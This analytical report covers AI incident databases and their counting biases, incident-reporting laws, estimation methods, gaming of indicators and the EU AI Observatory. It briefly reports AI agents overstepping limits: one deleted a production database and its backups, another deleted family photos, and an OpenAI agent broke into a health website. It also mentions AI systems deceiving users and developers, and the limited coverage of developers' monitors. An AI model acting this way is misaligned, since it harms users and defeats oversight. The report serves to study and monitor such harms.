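The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a scandal that returns to the news when a trial begins may count twice. The monitor switched to language models in November 2024. The OECD says it is relabelling older cases to match, but a jump in the count around that date could come from the new method.

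By 10 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap comes from what the OECD counts. The hazards it added that week included Norway's limits on new data centres, a forecast that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese optical parts. In one incident, Anthropic's model Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor recovered. Another was a survey in which 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI said their employers had later asked them to return. The survey and the deleted notes each add one to the total, although the survey describes many more people.

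### Why the counts rise and fall

Editors have to decide what counts as one incident, and there is often no right answer. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud, and many children ended up in foster care. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one per family. They also point out that nobody can say exactly when it began or ended, which makes it hard to place in a yearly chart.

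Counting entries instead of conversations can greatly change a trend. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, covering two conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests, and three composite accounts that drew on sources such as a statement from OpenAI about its users. Counting entries gives a sixfold rise and counting conversations gives a rise of at least five thousandfold, but neither is a good estimate of how much more often chatbots did this.

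Counts also depend on where editors search. Between May and July 2026 the database added 148 incidents, of which at least 15 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton (2026), the database's editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos prompted a search of Kosovo's local press for past cases that foreign media had ignored. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search also suggests that the record may lack many incidents from other countries. Editors could estimate how many reported incidents they normally miss by searching the local press of ten randomly chosen countries just as thoroughly.

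Without such searches, the lists lean towards the United States and famous companies. In AIAAIC, another public list, 46.9% of incidents were American, 6.5% British and 5.9% Chinese, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies had told investors about such risks, also warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's high count could reflect more harmful products, wider use or greater interest from journalists.

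Slow harms are the hardest to detect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from three public lists and found that each had reached the record through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, never through a child's own account. A lawsuit gives journalists an event to report, whereas a teenager's dependence on a chatbot develops gradually. Records of harm to workers have the same problem. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found that worker-related entries in the OECD's monitor clustered in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had recently taken place.

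Media interest also shifts over time. Chen and colleagues found that robot accidents were among the most prominent cases from 2015 to 2018 and then faded, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. Robot accidents probably continued after the coverage faded. Aviation has better records to compare with the news. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on a merged accident dataset, cites research showing that coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer.

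The probability that an AI harm gets reported could be rising or falling. Growing public interest makes reporters more likely to cover a failure, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, suggests that the second effect is much stronger and that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of harms. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure adjusts for growth in AI coverage but not for growth in AI use, and it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

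Reports about past years keep arriving too. In the summer of 2026, the AI Incident Database added a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* therefore warns that figures for past years can change. The latest year in any chart will usually look too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies nowcasting, a method from epidemiology that uses past reporting delays to estimate how many recent cases are still unreported. If half of a typical year's incidents are reported after the year ends, 200 reports by the end of the year would suggest about 400 incidents. Atherton's searches through old newspapers make those delays irregular, so the correction will be rough.

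Collecting from social media brings in more reports but introduces its own biases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered posts on X about AI systems that seemed to deceive their users. It notes that people tend to post about dramatic behaviour, that many users wouldn't recognise deception, and that confidentiality rules often stop professional developers from sharing transcripts.

### What the law requires companies to report

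Companies know about many harms that never reach the news, but they rarely disclose them. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has recorded official responses from the companies involved, and Richards and colleagues found a response for only 5.8% of new incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics cases, also found that developers and the organisations using their systems seldom disclosed incidents themselves. A legal duty to disclose incidents could fix much of this problem, but existing duties are narrow.

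The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days if someone has died and within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. This duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will not start until the high-risk rules take effect. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

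Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two sets of reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to combine them. They also think the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

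California's frontier AI law requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, concludes that nearly every incident it examined seems to fall outside the definition. If California received no reports in a year, that would therefore be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred.

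New York will have a similar law from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically on AI. Others may follow. In November, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a health department website, Australia's prime minister announced an AI safety regulator that will require rapid reports.

Even a broad reporting duty covers only the harms companies notice. Since 2021, for example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In roughly the first ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically. The agency warned that manufacturers without this telemetry may learn of a crash only if a customer complains,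 and that the figures aren't adjusted for miles driven.

Suppose two carmakers' fleets each have 100 crashes over the same distance. One company receives crash data automatically and reports 95, while the other relies on complaints and reports 20. The second company's cars will look almost five times as safe, although the two fleets are equally dangerous.

AI developers differ in the same way, because a company that invests more in detecting violations finds more of them. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two disclosed cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. A regulator could make companies' reports easier to compare by requiring each company to state what share of its systems' activity it monitors. The regulator could also test the monitoring by planting known violations and counting how many the company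 finds.

### What voluntary drug reporting misses

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have checked how complete those reports are. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the reports with fuller counts. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the figure was still about 85%.

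Scaling up reports by a single reporting rate is not a reliable correction. If only 6% of cases are reported, 60 reports would imply 1,000 cases. But the middle half of the studies put the missing share between 82% and 98%, so 60 reports could mean anything from about 330 to 3,000 cases. The reporting probability also varies by type of case, so multiplying every count by the same number would exaggerate serious reactions relative to mild ones.

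Lists of AI harms probably miss a larger share of cases than drug side-effect reports do. A doctor usually knows which pills a patient took, and in many countries reporting suspected side effects is a normal part of the job. Many people harmed by AI don't know that software was involved, and those who do may not know where to report it.

The number of voluntary reports also varies with events. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports, perhaps because a crash makes people more alert. It also cites interviews with pilots in Greece who held back reports because they feared blame, stigma and damage to their careers. Aviation usually addresses this fear through confidential reporting to a third party, which can reduce it, but the number of reports will still depend on people's willingness to send them.

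### Measuring exposure and harm directly

Exposure data is the most obvious gap. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, AI Incident Database founder McGregor (2026) asked whether AI is getting safer on a "miles traveled basis", as self-driving cars are. Cars have odometers, and AI companies log use just as precisely but publish little of that data.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question of this form: how many cases of a given harm occur per year in a given group of people or conversations? The analyst then estimates the trends in exposure and harm separately. Direct measurements are best. If there are none, the analyst can combine partial sources, for example by multiplying the number of adults in a census by the share of survey respondents who reported receiving a scam call with a cloned voice. If there are no partial sources either, experts can suggest a range.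 If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should publish no estimate and explain why. Few monitoring bodies are willing to do this, and more should be.

The method works best when reporting habits are stable. In the chatbot example, the reporting probability stayed at 10%, so reports rose by half when harms did, and the trend was right even though the level was ten times too low. But media interest in AI has changed a lot, so a trend taken from news reports needs checking against another source.

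The body must also choose what to divide the number of harms by. If the chatbot's 3 million questions came from the same 100,000 people who had asked 1 million the year before, harms per question halved while harms per person rose from 1 to 1.5 per 100 people. Developers will probably prefer the first figure and doctors the second, so the body should publish both.

*Random inspection* does not depend on how likely people are to report a harm. The monitoring body draws a random sample of a system's outputs and checks each one, whether or not anybody has complained. This works well for common harms, but rare ones require a large sample. If 1 answer in 2,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 5 harmful answers, and chance could easily make it 1 or 10. Checking 100,000 answers would give a much firmer figure, but an inspector reading two a minute would need more than 800 hours.

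An automated filter can reduce the work, as long as inspectors also check answers it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 10,000 of a million answers as suspicious. Inspectors read 500 of the flagged answers and find 20 harmful, which implies about 400 harmful answers among all 10,000. They also read 3,000 of the unflagged answers and find none. If *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, here 1 in 1,000. The 990,000 unflagged answers could therefore contain up to 990 harmful ones, more than twice as many as the flagged group. The inspectors would learn more from reading more unflagged answers than from finishing the flagged ones.

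Inspectors can sample decisions too. If they had reviewed a few hundred randomly chosen fraud accusations in the Dutch benefits case, they could have estimated the share that were wrong without waiting for parents and journalists to uncover the pattern. But inspection measures faulty outputs, and a faulty output doesn't always cause harm, since a patient may ignore the chatbot's bad advice.

To find out who was hurt, the monitoring body can survey people. Criminologists have done this for decades because many victims don't go to the police. The US government surveys a large random sample of households every year and typically finds that police heard about fewer than half of violent crimes.

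A victim survey on AI could ask 20,000 adults whether they had lost money in the past year to a caller using a cloned voice. If 100 said yes, the rate would be 0.5%, or about 250,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. The survey could also ask whom they told. If 6 of the 100 had gone to the police, the body could directly estimate the reporting probability for police records at 6%, though with so few reports the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

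Surveys miss people who died and people who don't know that an AI system was involved, so they suit fraud better than hidden discrimination in hiring. People also misremember dates and may report a scam from two years ago as recent. If victims are more willing to answer than other people, the survey will have the same selection bias as the lists it was meant to correct. Including the question in a general survey about money or health would reduce this bias.

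### Estimating the total from two lists

A monitoring body with two incomplete lists of harms can sometimes estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one list contains 120 cases of a certain harm, another contains 80, and 24 cases appear on both. The second list works as a test of the first, which caught 24 of its 80 cases, or 30%. If the first list catches 30% of all cases, its 120 cases imply a total of 400. In general,

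$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{cases on list 1} \times \text{cases on list 2}}{\text{cases on both}} = \frac{120 \times 80}{24} = 400$$

The two lists together contain 176 different cases, so about 224 of the estimated 400 are missing from both. The size of the overlap depends partly on chance, so the true total could be anywhere from about 280 to 500 even if everything else is right.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Two lists that rely on news break this assumption, because a harm that interests one newspaper will probably interest others. Suppose there were 2,000 harms, but only 400 were the kind that journalists cover. If one list caught 30% of those 400 and the other independently caught 20%, they would have 120 and 80 cases, with 24 in common. The formula would again give 400, leaving out the 1,600 harms that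 had no chance of appearing on either list.

Copying makes the estimate worse. Suppose the second list's editors read the first list and add 40 cases they had missed. They now have 120 cases, 64 of them shared, and the estimated total falls to 225 although the true total is the same. In the extreme case, one list is copied entirely from the other. MIT runs a tracker of AI incidents that takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, and comparing the two would suggest that no incidents are missing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* gives no estimate of missing accidents for a similar reason, because the lists needed for the comparison had already been merged.

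Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If the lists describe events so differently that the body recognises only 16 of the 24 shared cases, the estimate rises to 600. AI incidents are easy to mismatch because one list may record a wave of fake videos as a single incident while another may record each video separately.

A monitoring body could estimate how many cases a news-based list misses by comparing it with a list from a different source, such as complaints to a consumer agency, insurance claims or hospital records. For serious cases, these lists still overlap too much with the news-based list, because people who go to hospital are also more likely to make the news. The best second list is one the body draws at random, such as the victims found by its own survey, because journalists don't influence who is picked. If the survey finds 100 victims and 2 of them are on the news-based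 list, that list contains about 2% of cases.

Even with two news-based lists, 400 is a reasonable minimum for the number of harms if the matching is sound, and a better one than the 176 the body can see.

### What incomplete lists are good for

An incomplete list of incidents can reveal a new kind of harm long before anyone can measure how common it is. Between February and April 2026, Atherton noticed seven incidents in which AI agents had damaged the systems they were working on. One agent deleted a company's production database and its backups, and another deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. Seven incidents can't show how often agents do this, but they are a good reason to limit an agent's permission to delete files.

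People can also learn from lists about harms that have not yet reached them. Atherton's searches in the Balkans found fake videos of well-known local doctors selling miracle cures in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. The doctors differed by country but the scheme was much the same, so medical associations elsewhere could prepare for it.

Drug regulators look for patterns within their reports instead of treating the total as a count of side effects. A monitoring body could do the same. If self-harm accounts for 8% of reports about one chatbot (40 of 500) but 2% of reports about other chatbots (60 of 3,000), the difference is worth investigating. It doesn't prove that the first chatbot is more dangerous. A widely reported lawsuit might have encouraged its users to report self-harm, or the chatbot might have more teenage users.

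Investigation matters because news stories seldom explain what went wrong inside a system. Richards and colleagues describe one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published detailed findings, and a researcher used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Engineers learned more from that case than they could have from a count of crashes. A monitoring body with a small budget could thoroughly investigate a few incidents of each new type every year and add a question about each type to its next victim survey.

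## What happens when an indicator becomes a target

A count of AI users is useful partly because few people have any reason to change it. Once a government promises to raise the count, or an employer ranks staff by it, people start trying to raise the number. Some of them game it, meaning they raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure.

### Goodhart, Campbell and four ways to fail

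The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If Goodhart is right, a ministry that makes the AI adoption rate a target will no longer learn much about productivity from it. If Campbell is right too, the target may also make firms less productive, because staff will spend time producing evidence of AI use.

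Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which the link between an indicator and its goal breaks.

*Regressional* failure inflated the result from the best of ten clinics in the scheduling example, because selecting the highest scores also favours errors that raised them. Suppose a ministry gives extra AI licences to the 5% of offices that report the largest time savings. If true savings and reporting errors each have a standard deviation of one hour a week, the selected offices will report savings about 2.9 hours above average, but their true savings will be only about 1.5 hours above average. This happens even when nobody cheats, and it affects every imperfect indicator.

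*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among firms where 10% to 50% of staff use AI, higher use may well be associated with higher output, because people try the tool first on tasks it does well. A firm that pushes use to 100% also uses AI for tasks it does badly.

In *causal* failure, the government acts on the indicator but not on whatever used to produce it. More productive firms are more likely to use AI, perhaps because good managers cause both. If a ministry pays for licences at badly managed firms, the adoption rate will rise, but the firms will still be badly managed.

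*Adversarial* failure involves another party with different aims. A training company that earns a fee for each "AI-trained" worker may enrol people who already know the tool. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a possibly invented story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Only adversarial failure involves gaming. A monitoring body that responds to every misleading indicator by looking for cheating will therefore overlook errors that come from luck or mistaken beliefs about causation.

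The damage a target does depends partly on how far the indicator can drift from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimizing an indicator too hard may be useless or harmful, depending on how often the indicator and the goal are very far apart. This is a reason to prefer yes/no indicators. One employee can add only one to the number of people who used AI this week, but can add billions to the amount of text the company's AI tools have processed.

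### Job training in the United States

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor and unemployed Americans at more than 600 local centres. It aimed to raise trainees' long-run earnings above what they would have earned without training. Measuring that properly is slow and expensive. An experiment at 16 of the centres took seven years and cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor therefore based rewards on measures that were quicker to collect: the share of trainees who had a job, and their wages, on the day the centre closed their files. These rewards could add 20% to 30% to a successful centre's regular budget.

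*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used the experiment to test whether centres were rewarded for the right results. The 16 centres had randomly given some accepted applicants access to the programme and shut others out for 18 months, so the researchers could estimate how much training helped each of 43 overlapping groups, such as welfare recipients or people of a certain age. They compared each group's gains over 18 and 30 months with its score on the rewarded measures. The correlation was essentially zero, and negative in many of the comparisons, so centres could earn more by serving groups that gained less. One likely reason is that good training encourages people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), a later analysis by the same researchers, reaches the same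 conclusion but calls it suggestive for the rest of the programme because the 16 centres had volunteered.

Managers could improve their scores by enrolling people who would have found a job anyway, because the reward depended on whether a trainee had a job. Economists call this *cream skimming*. Heckman and colleagues review evidence that accepted applicants who were black, came from poorer families or had not finished high school were less likely to end up enrolled. But caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured the applicants with the worst prospects, against their centre's financial interest.

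Cream skimming also wasted less money than critics feared. Training raised women's earnings by about $800 over 18 months at almost every percentile between the 20th and 90th, assuming it left their ranking by earnings unchanged. Choosing a strong applicant over an average one therefore sacrificed little of the programme's earnings gains, though it was unfair to the people the law was meant to help.

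Managers could also choose when to record a result. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how centres in an earlier programme kept some trainees' files open for two or three years after last contact so that their failures wouldn't count. Under the new programme, centres had to close each file within 90 days of the last training service. They closed employed trainees' files at once, before the trainees could lose their jobs, and kept the others open until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. If centres had closed every file on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower.

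Training centres also timed failures around the end of the year. Suppose the standard is 64%, and a centre has closed 150 files, 97 of them for people with jobs, which is 65%. It also has ten unemployed trainees whose files are still open. Closing those files now would cut its rate to 61% and lose it the award, so it waits until the new year. A centre at 80% or 50% has no such reason to wait, because closing ten more files wouldn't change whether it gets the award. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the data, and it is hard to explain as a way of helping trainees. The centres that manipulated timing most also had the smallest gains in trainees' earnings, which suggests that the effort took resources away from training.

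### Ambulances and waiting times in England

In 2001 the English government began rating hospitals from zero to three stars each year, based heavily on a few key targets. Six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals got no stars in the first year lost their jobs. The government began rating ambulance services in 2002. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror".

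One key target for ambulance services was to respond within 8 minutes to 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) counted how many services met this and other standards.

| Standard | Weight in star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it, 2004–05 (of 31) |
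|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls, 75% within 8 minutes | Heavy | 3 | 26 |
| Life-threatening calls, 95% within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Heavy | 19 | 25 |
| Other emergency calls, 95% within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Light, then none | 13 | 7 |
| Other emergency calls, 75% within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Services improved most where failure had the worst consequences. (The figure of 7 covers only the first half of the year, just after the government dropped that target.) Wales had the same 8-minute target but no star ratings. It missed the target, which its government then lowered to 65% and later to 60%. Waiting lists for hospital treatment followed a similar pattern. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English list had waited over a year, compared with 10% of patients on Scottish lists, 16% on Welsh lists and 22% in Northern Ireland.

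Some of the reported improvement in England was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Their records showed a spike in arrivals at 8 minutes and suspiciously few just after. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% at some services to over 50% at others.

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Doctors reported that some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Inspectors found patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

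An independent survey of patients gives some idea of how much of the improvement was real. According to the official figures, the share of emergency patients who spent less than four hours in the department rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05, but the share of patients who reported this in the survey rose only from 69% in 2002–03 to 77%. Patients misremember times, but they presumably did so in both surveys. Waiting times therefore probably did fall, by perhaps half as much as the official figures showed.

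### Adoption targets and usage quotas

The European Union wants at least 75% of its businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm that moves its accounting software to the cloud can count as much as one that runs a factory with AI, so the EU could reach 75% with little growth in AI use. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) put AI use at 13.5% of businesses and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones. Eurostat's figure for 2025 was 20%.

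This target is fairly safe from cheating, since national statistical offices run the survey and a firm gains nothing by answering yes. It is more open to causal failure. Software companies now build AI assistants into ordinary office programs, so a firm can become an AI user by renewing a licence. Subsidised licences would raise the rate in the same way.

The Commission's choice of monitor is a bigger worry. Its AI Observatory will develop the key performance indicators, but it is meant to boost AI use as well as monitor it. Bevan and Hood note that Soviet officials who supervised factories were judged on the same indicators as the factories, and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming. An observatory that shares the Commission's wish for higher adoption has little reason to ask whether new users benefit from AI.

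Employers have set much cruder targets. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. According to Futurism, which cites the Financial Times, it gave employees individual usage targets and ranked them by *tokens*, the units of text that AI models process. Staff responded by using the company's AI agent for personal or trivial tasks, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The practice is common enough to have a name, "tokenmaxxing". One Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that the aim was to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI", rather than to top the leaderboard.

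At Meta, a leaderboard covered about 85,000 employees and more than 60 trillion tokens, according to People Managing People's *Don't Lose the Plot*. The top user used 281 billion tokens in a month, an average of about 108,000 a second. If the total covers the same month, that person used about 400 times the average employee's tokens. Nobody can read that fast, so most of the usage must have come from software running by itself. Some of that may be valuable work, but the token count doesn't distinguish it from waste.

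The employee who ran Meta's leaderboard took it down two days after the press reported on it. Fortune quotes a notice that called it "a fun way for people to look at tokens". But Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, so employees had reason to take even an informal ranking seriously.

Inflated use can distort a monitoring body's figures even if the body has never set a quota. An AI company's logs include pointless tasks as well as useful ones, so a body that relies on those logs will report growth in AI use at work that is partly a reaction to leaderboards.

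Public programmes are often judged by the number of people trained, firms supported or "use cases" found. With €1 million, an agency could put 2,000 people through a 40-hour course at €500 each, or show 200,000 people a webinar at €5 each. If it has to report people trained, the webinar looks a hundred times better. An advice centre that counts supported firms has the same incentive as the American training centres to pick clients who would have adopted AI anyway. An office that needs more use cases can list one chatbot five times, once for each team, and record each entry on launch day, before it knows whether the teams will keep using it.

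### Defences and their costs

*Paired indicators* make it harder to gain by gaming one number. A ministry that tracks the share of letters staff draft with AI could also track how many letters it has to correct. Gaming one indicator must make the other worse. The American training programme paired the employment rate with the cost per trainee who found a job. Because each centre's budget was fixed, it could cut that cost only by placing more people, which the employment rate already rewarded. Both measures therefore favoured quick placements over long courses.

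Both indicators in a pair also need enough weight to influence behaviour. English ambulance services had a target for less urgent calls, but it carried less weight and did little to protect those patients. Pairing also requires the monitoring body to collect more data. The body can no longer report one simple headline figure, because somebody has to decide how many extra corrections are acceptable in exchange for a ten-point rise in AI use.

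*Measuring change from a baseline* gives less credit to organisations that start out ahead. But it gives organisations a reason to start low and, if this year's result sets next year's target, a reason not to do too well. Bevan and Hood quote an old remark about Soviet industry, that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An advice centre that could help 200 firms this year may stop at 110 to keep next year's target easy. The body can reduce these incentives by taking the baseline from records that predate the announcement and keeping it fixed for several years, though the baseline then becomes increasingly out of date. It still needs a comparison group when AI use is rising everywhere.

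A related approach is to pay more for harder cases. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that when the training programme made it more rewarding to enrol people from particular groups, caseworkers enrolled more of them. That reduced cream skimming between groups, but caseworkers could still choose the most promising people within each group.

Unannounced checks catch false records. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. If the monitoring body chooses whom to visit at random, it can also estimate how common errors are among those it didn't visit.

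Bevan and Hood would keep some details of how the government measures performance secret until afterwards, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. A monitoring body would lose too much trust by hiding its method, but it can publish the method and keep only the list of visits secret. Visits still take staff time and may annoy the people whose cooperation the body needs. They also won't find gaming that leaves the records accurate, as at the eye hospital, which really did see its new patients on time.

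Separating published statistics from funding decisions removes the most obvious reason to inflate the statistics. Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes testing whether a measure tracks the organisation's true goal less closely once rewards depend on it. Data from a public organisation fit this pattern. A monitoring body could run the same test if it collected data on an indicator for a year or two before anyone attached money to it.

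Separation doesn't remove every pressure, because managers care about their reputations. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published some hospitals' quality scores, gave others their scores privately, and gave a third group no scores. The hospitals with published scores tried significantly harder to improve, although those with poor scores didn't lose patients as a result. So a body that wants honest answers should also avoid naming the firms and offices that supply them. But then voters can't find out which office is doing badly, and funders must collect their own evidence.

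*Replacing indicators on a schedule* gives people less time to learn how to game each one. In 1990 the training programme stopped rewarding employment on the day a trainee's file closed and began to measure it three months later. In a survey in early 1994, nine of eleven administrators told Courty and Marschke that their staff had begun to monitor trainees during those three months. Some centres offered childcare or transport, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month. All the administrators said they offered no further help after that. The change may have done some good, but it also delayed the gaming by three months.

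Replacing an indicator also breaks the time series, as happened when the US Census Bureau introduced its new question on AI use. Running the old and new indicators side by side for a while reduces this problem but doubles the work. The monitoring body can also keep one plain question unchanged for decades and never attach a reward to it.

### When a gamed target still does good

Bevan and Hamblin think that if nobody games a target, probably nobody takes it seriously. Wales and Scotland avoided public shaming, and their ambulance services missed the 8-minute target by wide margins. In England, which used public shaming, some records were falsified, but many ambulances arrived faster. Officials had estimated that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 having heart attacks, so even a partly false improvement could have been worthwhile. Bevan and Hamblin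 conclude that governments should design defences against gaming along with the target.

The harm can grow, however, as people adapt. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, ambulance services were eventually recalling one in four dispatched vehicles before they arrived, and patients in no immediate danger, who were not covered by a target, sometimes waited several hours. A national review then chose to base new targets on patients' needs.

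The ambulance target stayed worthwhile for so long despite gaming because it was close to what people wanted. Reaching a patient within 8 minutes is valuable in itself, but using more tokens is valuable only to the company that sells them. The best argument for a usage quota is that it gets reluctant staff to try a tool they will later choose to use. An employer could test this by setting a quota for a random half of its teams for three months. Six months after the quota ended, it could compare how often the two halves used AI and how long they took to do the same kinds of work.

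## Mandate, data access and publication rules

The European Commission is setting up the EU's AI Observatory, which will produce many of the figures by which people judge the Commission's AI policy. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy gives the Observatory a short mandate to provide "robust indicators" of AI's impact in each sector the strategy covers, follow changes in the labour market, support discussions with industry and inform the planned investment target. The Commission is putting about €1 billion from its funding programmes into the strategy, so a disappointing indicator would embarrass the Commission, which publishes it.

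### The EU AI Observatory so far

The observatory is running late. After its planned opening date, a European Commission notice still described its work in the future tense, and it appears to have published no indicators by early December. Under the strategy, the AI Board, where member states discuss AI policy, is also due to receive regular updates on the strategy's forum for companies and other interested groups. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a short account of the board's November meeting, mentions the forum's summit and a discussion of AI incidents, but not the observatory.

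The strategy's governance chapter does not specify a host, budget or number of staff. The Commission's digital department is the most likely host because it runs the adoption programme. The Joint Research Centre could do much of the technical work, since it already monitors AI uptake with methods from the earlier AI Watch project.

The observatory plans to use two sources that are fairly safe from selective reporting: official statistics on AI use from Eurostat and national offices, and the OECD investment method. The sector discussions are more worrying. According to the European Commission's *Apply AI Alliance*, yearly workshops will "gather data on new AI use cases" as input to policy. Organisations that want to attend sign up to a catalogue and write a post presenting their activities, and the Commission then decides whom to invite. These volunteers can describe obstacles to using AI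 but can't show how often it works.

The European Commission is also paying for another observatory. Its Horizon Europe call for a project to coordinate European work on generative AI requires the winner to act as "a global observatory for GenAI". A fuller copy of the call from Ideal-ist, which helps applicants find EU research calls, adds an inventory of use cases and an assessment of uptake to the winner's tasks. The winner will therefore assess the same community it is supposed to help.

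There is still a good case for placing an observatory close to the programme it monitors. The officials who award the grants know who applied, and they write the application forms and contracts. They can withhold a project's first payment until it is registered, or decide by lot which hospital gets a tool first, while an outside body can only ask them to. They also have to act on the findings, and they could easily overlook reports from a separate unit.

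Goodger and Wierzbicka want the European Commission's employment department to house an EU counterpart to the UK's AI Economics Institute. It would publish live dashboards, and participants at their Brussels workshop ranked vacancies for junior staff among the most important things to track. Germany's labour ministry already has an AI Observatory, as *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) notes. A labour ministry has less reason to exaggerate the benefits of AI, but it may pay more attention to lost jobs than to benefits such as better medical scans. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum (2025), an industry group, described the EU body as an instrument to make "progress in AI integration measurable", which assumes that more integration is progress.

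Eurostat offers a middle way. It is a department of the Commission, but EU law makes its director-general solely responsible for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. The strategy does not give the observatory this protection.

### What older separations achieved

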